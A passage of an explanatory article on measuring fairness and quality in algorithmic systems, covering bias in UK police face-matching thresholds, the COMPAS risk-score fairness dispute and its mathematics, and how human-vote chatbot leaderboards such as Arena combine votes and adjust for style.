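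A later test of live recognition software from another company, Corsight, followed the same pattern. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* says the laboratory considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. It reports no significant differences at 55 and 63 but gives no result for 50.

### The defence that people check every match

The Home Office's main defence is that the software never decides anything alone. It says a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the match again, and police must look for other evidence before acting. The police also reissued their training and guidance after the test. Their documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, although Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

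Human checks can prevent most of the harm and still leave it unequally distributed. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of false matches in every group. At a threshold of 0.80, the false matches that get past them per 1,000 searches would fall from 55 to about 2.8 for Black people, from 40 to 2 for Asian people and from 0.4 to 0.02 for white people. The gaps between groups would be much smaller, but the ratios would stay the same. The ratios could grow if reviewers find it harder to tell apart faces from some groups. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't measure how well reviewers do.

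Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that false matches waste police time, so a longer list of leads doesn't always help even the police.

In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, objected that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. It asked for urgent clarification. The campaign group Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police kept expanding the use of a system they knew was biased. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, described the bias as built in and concerning.

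Lowering the threshold again was a value choice that could have been defended in public, for instance by showing how many serious crimes the extra leads had helped to solve. Keeping the test results from the regulator is harder to defend, because it left outsiders unable to question how the police and the Home Office had weighed missed suspects against false matches.

### The 2026 inspection

The government asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine these searches, including whether the bias had affected anybody. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings. In some cases, officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept custody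 photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been on the database were at risk of a false match.

These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, which depends on the checks being done. Incomplete records also make it hard to count the people affected by false matches.

CaraComp reports 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The total works out to about 24,300 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the national database. If most of them were searches of that database, police can't have used the stricter September 2024 threshold for much of the year, because only 14% of searches returned a possible match under it. A lower threshold would also raise the share of searches that return a match, so the 74% is not evidence that the software had become better at finding suspects.

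Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported in 2025 that the inspectorate had itself encouraged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search available databases before closing any investigation with a usable image. More searches should identify more suspects, but at a fixed threshold they also produce more false matches for officers to check.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

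### The replacement software

Better software can reduce false matches without missing more suspects. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using an old version of Cognitec's product, which the company had since improved. The Home Office chose software from another company, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service.

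In the laboratory's test, Idemia's software gave every true match a score of at least 3981 and every false candidate at most 3051. (Cognitec uses a different scale.) With any threshold between those scores, the software found everyone who was in the test database and returned no false matches for any group. At a lower threshold that produced false matches in 2% of searches, the rate was 2.4% for Black volunteers and 1.5% for white volunteers. Cognitec's rates at a similar overall error rate were much further apart, at 5.5% and 0.04%.

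A perfect score on a test of 401 people still leaves some uncertainty about each group. If none of 60 Black women has a false match, up to about 5% of Black women in general could still be prone to one under the same conditions. The gap between the scores of true and false matches could also close in real use, because poor pictures lower the scores of true matches and a database of 19 million photographs will contain closer lookalikes than one of 180,000.

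The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026, but does not appear to have published the results. Police will also have to choose a threshold for the new software. If they lower it to get more leads from poor pictures, some false matches will reappear. When the threshold was set so that 5% of searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women.

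## The COMPAS risk score: two fairness tests on the same defendants

The National Physical Laboratory judged police face-matching software by whether it made errors equally often for each group. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica applied a similar test to COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and concluded that it was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied with a different test on which the program treated Black and white defendants about equally, and both sides' calculations were correct.

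ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida. Most people booked into jail there answered a questionnaire, and COMPAS gave them a score from 1 to 10, which the county used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica combined medium and high as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says that those scores attract more interest from supervising agencies.

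### The same errors, divided by different totals

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.8%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Both kinds of error therefore worked against Black defendants.

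Northpointe started with the people COMPAS had rated higher risk. Among them, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the rating meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica accepted this in its reply, but pointed out that the wrong predictions still affected the two groups unequally.

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same wrong ratings, 805 for Black defendants and 349 for white ones, by different totals. As a share of everyone rated higher risk (2,174 Black and 854 white defendants), the wrong ratings were 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often on ProPublica's measure, but on Northpointe's its warnings were wrong slightly more often about white defendants, though chance could explain that small gap. The results differ so much because COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants as higher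 risk and only 35% of white ones, so Northpointe's test divides the 805 by a much larger total than the 349.

### Why a score can't pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. For any group,

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk.

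The formula comes from counting the wrong warnings. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these correct warnings, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong warnings. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica's counts give these values:

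| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

If a score has the same PPV and FNR for both groups, the last two factors are equal but the first still differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. The next table shows what would happen if COMPAS had its overall error rates or its overall PPV in both groups. Each cell gives the figure for Black defendants first.

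| | Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | Reoffenders rated low risk | Higher-risk people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual COMPAS | 45% and 23% | 28% and 48% | 63% and 59% |
| Equal PPV and FNR | 42% and 26% | 37% and 37% | 61% and 61% |
| Equal error rates | 32% and 32% | 37% and 37% | 67% and 56% |

In the second row, the difference in base rates alone produces a 16-point gap in false positive rates, compared with the actual gap of 21 points. In the third row, the error rates are equal, but a "higher risk" rating now means a 67% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and 56% for a white one. A score can pass both tests only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if it never flags anybody wrongly.

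Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off between low and high. The first of their three conditions, calibration, requires that, for example, about 30% of the people in each group who score 30% reoffend. The second requires that people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires that people who do reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

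A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who don't. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and therefore *y* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)](1 − *x*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when one of those two special cases nearly holds. The result applies to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates.

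### Whom each test protects

ProPublica's test protects people who will not reoffend by requiring that their chance of being wrongly rated higher risk not depend on race. Chouldechova calculates how a difference in that chance affects them when a higher rating brings a harsher penalty. If a higher rating adds six months in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve on average 6 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 1.3 months, more than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

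Criminal records and age explain part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

Northpointe's test protects people who rely on the rating, including judges and the public they are trying to keep safe. It also gives defendants some protection, because if a rating meant 67% for one group and 56% for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to take race into account when reading it. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point in favour of calibration, but don't recommend any one definition of fairness.

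How a risk score is used can change who is harmed by its errors. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, such as treatment that might prevent another offence. Someone wrongly rated higher risk then receives help they didn't need, while a reoffender wrongly rated low risk misses out. In the Broward data, white defendants were more often wrongly rated low risk.

Fixing one inequality also shifts harm onto other people, in this case the victims of reoffenders whom COMPAS misses. Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping the rating's meaning the same for both groups, would require COMPAS to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%, or roughly 1,300 people instead of 532. She suggests it may sometimes be better to let the rating's meaning differ, which a court could do by setting a different cut-off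 for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

COMPAS did not pass Northpointe's kind of test when men were compared with women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women rated high risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. Whether the rating seems to mean the same thing for everybody therefore depends on which subgroups the evaluator checks.

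The cut-off also affected the results. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. When ProPublica tried this, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Raising the cut-off increased the ratio between the two rates from about two to about three, but reduced the difference from 21 percentage points to 11. The same disagreement between ratios and differences arose with the police face searches.

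A higher cut-off also misses more reoffenders. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. By the formula for weighing two errors, a court that accepted the lower estimate should flag anyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending, and at 15 times the threshold falls to about 6%. Among people COMPAS rated low risk, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants reoffended. The estimates would therefore justify flagging the average "low risk" defendant, which suggests that the harm of being wrongly jailed has little weight in them.

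### A new arrest is not the same as a new crime

Both tests treat a new arrest as proof of reoffending and the lack of one as proof of good behaviour. Police leave many crimes unsolved. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that they cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group than from the other, the base rates are wrong, and so are the results of the fairness tests.

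As an extreme example, suppose police caught every Black reoffender in Broward County, but 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended without being caught. Both groups would then have a reoffending rate of 51%. If COMPAS had rated those 296 people the same way as other white defendants without a new arrest, 67% of white defendants rated higher risk would have reoffended, against 63% of Black ones. The false positive rates would still be 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. COMPAS would then look biased against Black defendants on both tests, and the difference in base rates could no longer explain why.

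Police surely missed some Black reoffenders too, so nobody should take the figures in this example as estimates. Arrest records can't show how far the example is from the truth. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, published in August 2025, tries to reduce the problem by forecasting new convictions within three years instead of arrests. This excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it still misses reoffenders whom police never caught.

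Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in the files ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years. An error in the number of reoffenders in such a sample would change the base rates and the shares Northpointe relied on. It would affect the false positive rate less, because that rate uses only people who did not reoffend. Correcting such an error is a matter of fact, and neither side's view of fairness gives a reason to keep it.

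### Untrained people against the algorithm

Whichever fairness test a court prefers, it also needs to know whether COMPAS predicts better than people do. In 2018 Dressel and Farid reported that it was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, including their age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

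The human baseline depends on how the answers are combined. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, shows that individuals ranged from 38% to 80% correct. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67% of the time. COMPAS did slightly better than the average person and slightly worse than the group. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, stress that its lead over individuals was statistically significant. The individual figure is the closer comparison for bail, which a single judge usually decides, while the majority vote would be more relevant to a parole board.

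Bansak also objected to scoring only yes-or-no answers, since courts can use a probability to weigh different options. When he treated the share of participants who predicted reoffending as the group's probability, that estimate was often too close to 0% or 100%. Statistical models he fitted to the same data gave more reliable probabilities. Algorithms can therefore do better than the group, but these models were his own, so the result is only weak evidence about COMPAS.

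Holsinger and colleagues argued that the experiment made the task unusually easy. Participants saw little besides facts that predict reoffending, whereas a judge also reads about a defendant's family, health and finances, and hears from victims. Participants could also learn from immediate feedback, but judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested some of these objections with 645 online participants, who made 50 predictions each. Some participants received feedback. The team repeated the original task and also asked people to predict new arrests for violent crime, which were much rarer. They told participants how common reoffending was in each set of cases.

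| | Any new arrest | New arrest for violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants who had one | 48% | 11% |
| COMPAS | 65% correct | 89% correct |
| People with feedback (last 10 answers) | 64% correct | 83% correct |
| People without feedback | 62% correct | 60% correct |
| Predicting that nobody would have one | 52% correct | 89% correct |

On the original task, people again did about as well as COMPAS, even without feedback. They did much worse than COMPAS on violent crime because they kept overestimating the risk. These overestimates were errors rather than a value choice to be cautious, since participants earned the largest bonus by reporting the probabilities they really believed. Feedback corrected much of the problem.

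Anybody could match COMPAS's 89% accuracy by predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime, but that would be useless for deciding whom to supervise. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk, using two sets of offenders from other states and a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. In one set, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, while the tool's riskiest half contained 74%. Picking people at random would give 50%. In the other set, the figures were 57% for participants and 62% for the tool.

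Those figures come from participants who were given ten extra facts about each offender, such as employment and drug use, but no feedback. With only a few basic facts, people generally ranked offenders about as well as the tools did. The extra facts hardly changed people's performance, but they improved the predictions of Lin and colleagues' own statistical models.

The two studies agree where their conditions match. Which study's conditions are closer to a courtroom's is mostly a question of fact, and Lin and colleagues' seem closer on feedback and on how rare violent crime is. But neither study tested judges. Lin and colleagues cite other research in which algorithms outperformed judges and correctional officers. They suggest that courts could ask judges to record their predictions and then tell them the outcomes. This might improve the judges' estimates, at least for rare crimes.

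### Courts and prisons since the dispute

In 2016, in the case of a defendant named Loomis, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. According to Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*, the court held that this did not violate the right to due process if judges kept the score's limitations in mind. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Slobogin (2026) criticises that ruling in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*. The Wisconsin court warned that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on the state's own population, but still let judges use it. It also let the developer keep details of the tool secret, which made it harder for defendants to find out whom they had been compared with. Slobogin argues that an independent body should check each tool before courts rely on it, and again as populations and policing change.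 The checks would cover how well the tool separates high-risk from low-risk people and how closely its probabilities match what happens.

Slobogin uses the human comparisons to argue that evidence from such tools can help a court. Lin and colleagues' results support this, but less strongly than the article suggests. The article calls the richer information "noisier" and implies that judges, who face even more noise, would do even worse. In the experiment, all the extra facts were relevant, and people did about as well with them as without. It is still unknown how much irrelevant information harms a judge's predictions.

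Researchers still use the dispute to explain why fairness is hard to regulate, as in *Algorithmic fairness* (August 2025). Officials also continue to introduce new scores. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that Michigan planned to start testing a new prisoner classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December. The state expects it to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the current system, but did not explain in its announcement how it calculated that figure.

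The Broward data show why "30% more accurate" is unclear by itself. Of the people COMPAS rated higher risk for violent crime, 20% were later arrested for one. Raising that to 26% would be a 30% improvement, but about three-quarters of the warnings would still be wrong. The figure could also mean 30% fewer errors overall. It can't mean a 30% rise in the share of correct predictions if that share is already 89%, since the result would exceed 100%. The difference matters to Michigan's prisoners because their classification affects how freely they can move and whether they can get job training or higher education.

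## Chatbot rankings by human vote: whose preferences are counted

People can later check a risk score like COMPAS against arrest records, though imperfectly, but much of what they ask of chatbots, such as a poem or advice about a difficult relative, has no right answer. Several companies therefore rank chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor picks a winner, calls it a tie or says both are bad.

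### From votes to one score per chatbot

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each chatbot a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two chatbots of equal strength each win half the time, and a gap of 0.405 gives the stronger one a 60% chance. Adding two gaps in strength multiplies the corresponding odds. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Arena can therefore rank two chatbots that voters have never compared directly.

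The formula contains no information about the voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula treats all votes as if they came from one average person. If A beats B in 60% of votes, the scores are the same whether each voter picks A 60% of the time or 60% of voters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B.

Suppose there are two groups of voters. The larger group prefers A in 60% of its votes, and the smaller group prefers B in 80%. If the larger group casts 60% of the votes, A's win rate is

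0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44.

| Larger group's share of votes | A's win rate | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | B |
| 75% | 50% | Tie |
| 80% | 52% | A |

The ranking reverses between the first and last rows, although no voter's preferences change. B wins in the first row, even though most voters belong to the group that leans towards A, because the smaller group favours B by a wider margin.

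The table shows shares of votes, which can differ from shares of people. If 80% of visitors belong to the larger group but members of the smaller group vote 1.5 times as often, the larger group casts about 73% of the votes and B comes first. Frequent voters count for more on Arena. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes from spring and summer 2025 were the first in their conversation, while one conversation had 118 votes. Counting every vote instead of only the first lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This was partly because later votes come mid-conversation, and the Gemini models did worse when other companies' chatbots had written the earlier answers.

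Arena has made several corrections to its voting data, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to votes on pairs of chatbots that are rarely compared, and in September 2025 it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked statistically abnormal. These changes affect which chatbots are judged fairly and exclude some careless voters, but they don't make the remaining voters representative of any particular population.

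The questions are also unrepresentative. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025 by topic and found that software development and AI made up about 30% of the questions. More than 1,000 questions were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them.

### HUMAINE's sample of Americans and Britons

One remedy is to choose the voters, as Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did in the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research and so has an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in 22 overlapping groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots, and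 after at least three exchanges said which was better overall and on four narrower qualities.

The analysis covered 28 chatbots. Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula to allow ties and estimated how far each group's preferences differed from the average. They then used census data to weight each group by its share of the population. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, and a DeepSeek model came second.

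The rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. It ranked fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age.

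Gemini came first in the older groups in both countries, but young Americans put Magistral ahead of it. A site whose visitors were mostly young Americans could therefore have ranked a different one of the same 28 chatbots first.

Ranks within a group are less certain than the overall ranking because they are based on fewer votes, and below the top two, many chatbots had scores too close to tell apart. Even randomly chosen groups of people with identical tastes would produce somewhat different rankings. But this chance variation should affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups, so the larger shifts by age are probably real.

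The study could still miss disagreements within its groups. It adds together separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Black Britons. Some combinations also had very little data. For example, there were only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party.

Weighting by the census is a value choice too. It suits a government that wants a chatbot for all its citizens, including those who have never used one. A company whose customers are mostly students would do better with the ranking for ages 18 to 34. Neither group of voters represents the rest of the world.

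There is also a choice about what to average. HUMAINE averages the groups' strength scores, whereas Arena's pooled votes amount to averaging win rates. In the two-group example, if the larger group has 76% of the weight, A wins 50.4% of the votes. But A's average lead in strength is

0.76 × 0.405 − 0.24 × 1.386 ≈ −0.02,

which puts B slightly ahead. Averaging strengths gives lopsided preferences more influence. The two methods disagree only when the larger group has between 75% and about 77% of the weight, so this matters much less than who votes.

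Rankings also depend on the question put to voters. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall verdict, probably because ordinary conversations seldom test a chatbot's ethics. The paper's results section puts Gemini first on every quality, but its discussion section puts DeepSeek first on communication style. At the time, Gemini ranked 13th on HELM, which averages automatically scored tests.

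### Rankings for individual voters

Individual users may disagree even more than age groups do. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) made a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared it with the overall ranking. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a chatbot.

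The same votes produced very different results under Elo, a rating system from chess. Every chatbot starts with 1,000 points, and after each vote the winner takes points from the loser, taking more if the result is a surprise. Elo rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking.

| | Bradley–Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.04 | 0.43 |
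| 95% interval for the average | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.39 to 0.48 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Both columns use the same people and votes, so differences in taste can't explain the gap. Each person's Elo ratings start from equal scores and use only that person's votes, so their agreement with the overall ranking must come from those votes, not from the calculation. This counts against the suggestion by Gârbacea and colleagues that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences which Elo smooths towards the overall ranking.

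A more likely explanation is that Bradley–Terry works badly with so little data. The users averaged 59 questions each, and some had only 25, spread over 20 chatbots. If each question produced one vote, an average user judged each chatbot about six times. A chatbot that wins all its contests has no finite Bradley–Terry strength, because raising the estimate always improves the fit. A chatbot with a true win rate of 80% would win all six contests about a quarter of the time. When several chatbots win every contest, their order depends on details of the software. This may not explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.43, but it is a good reason not to read 0.04 as a measure of how much people disagree.

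The Elo correlation of 0.43 is also hard to interpret, because each person cast so few votes that it would be well below 1 even if everyone had the same tastes. Suppose all 115 people agreed and the chatbots' true win rates were spread evenly from 20% to 80%. With six contests per chatbot, the win rates observed for one person would typically be off by about 19 percentage points. By a rough calculation, a ranking based on those win rates would correlate with the true ranking at about 0.65, or 0.5 for somebody with only 25 votes. If the true win rates ran only from 35% to 65%, the correlations would be about 0.4 and 0.27. Noise alone could therefore produce a correlation of 0.43, though people's tastes may also differ.

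Gârbacea and colleagues give some further evidence that people's rankings really differ. They trained a program to predict a person's ranking from the topics and writing style of that person's questions. Its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than the error from predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they tested it on only 18 people and chose its design by how well it did on those same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users. A stronger test would split each person's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does.

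Few visitors vote often enough for such a test. The 115 active users made up less than 1% of the 13,383 people in the data. Arena reports that in Chatbot Arena's first three months, 53,000 votes came from about 19,000 IP addresses, an average of fewer than three per address.

### Adjusting for style

In 2024 the researchers who ran Chatbot Arena wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and Anthropic's Claude models so low. They suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

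log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* is a difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages, and each γ estimates how much that difference sways voters. For length, *z* starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so a gap between 20 and 40 words counts for far more than one between 500 and 520. (The site counts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) LMSYS then rescales the differences to make their effects comparable. The strengths that come out estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

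Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a difference of one unit on the rescaled length measure would give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning.

| Chatbot | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
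| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control left the leader in place but reversed the order of several other models. The ranking also depends on which features are controlled for. GPT-4o mini stays ahead of Claude 3 Opus when the adjustment covers only length but falls behind when it also covers formatting, although a one-place gap, as in the last column, may not mean much.

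LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added tone and emojis to length and formatting in the ranking formula. A Google model labelled the tone of each answer, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With all four factors in the formula, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Length still mattered much more than tone, and emojis had almost no effect.

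### Is style a bias or a preference?

Some influences on votes are plainly biases. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one kind of contest favoured the answer on the left, and it corrected for this. An answer's position is no reason to prefer a chatbot, so the correction fixed an error.

Users may have good reasons to prefer longer or formatted answers. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and an answer that explains its reasoning is usually longer and may also be more accurate. LMSYS acknowledges that if better answers tend to be longer, style control wrongly attributes some of their quality to length and penalises the chatbots that wrote them. It proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

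There is also evidence that style can distract people from mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical. Jung and colleagues studied Arena votes on mathematics questions with a definite answer, using two AI models to mark the responses. When only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, presumably based on the explanation.

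Those votes don't all favour longer answers. Jung and colleagues labelled half of the winning answers as concise and almost half as elaborate. Style control, like Bradley–Terry, assumes an average voter. It uses one set of γ values for everybody, so it can't account for some voters preferring short answers and others preferring long ones.

Whether to use style control depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants to know which chatbot people enjoy using has little reason to adjust for a feature they enjoy. Someone looking for medical information would be better served by a ranking that gives no credit for cheerful formatting, and better still by a test of accuracy, since style control doesn't check facts. Even if users like long answers, one reason to use style control is that developers could otherwise climb the ranking by training chatbots to write more, which is easier than making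 them more capable.

Arena mostly favors controlling for style. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view in late October 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon first. But in August 2025 Arena left style control out of its ranking of chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. Scale AI's rival ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Controlling for loading time makes sense for comparing the quality of answers, but people who use a chatbot all day may reasonably care how long they wait.

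### Making room for minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose changing how votes are combined so that a chatbot liked by a large minority can rank near the top. In their hypothetical example, 60% of users rank six chatbots from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Bradley–Terry produces the majority's order, so a minority user who tries the top three sees only the three they like least.

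The alternative relies on a condition called local stability. A list of the top *k* chatbots meets this condition if there is no chatbot off the list that more than 1/*k* of users prefer to every chatbot on it. The Bradley–Terry top three fails because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*, which is above the limit of one-third. The top two passes because the limit there is a half. Moving *f* up to third place, behind *a* and *b*, would satisfy the condition for lists of every length.

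However, a chatbot's position would then no longer show how popular it is. In this example, *f* would take third place although 60% of users consider it the worst of the six. That is defensible for a shortlist that people will try for themselves, but it would mislead an employer who has to choose one chatbot for everyone and assumes third place means third best.

To test whether the problem could arise in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters from Arena data. They used the 20 highest-ranked chatbots and the 20 largest categories of question, and created a cluster of simulated users around each category's ranking. When users within a cluster had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and top five. The researchers' own methods met it for lists of every length. The simulation treats people who ask about different subjects as different groups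 of voters, so it shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure how many real users it affects.

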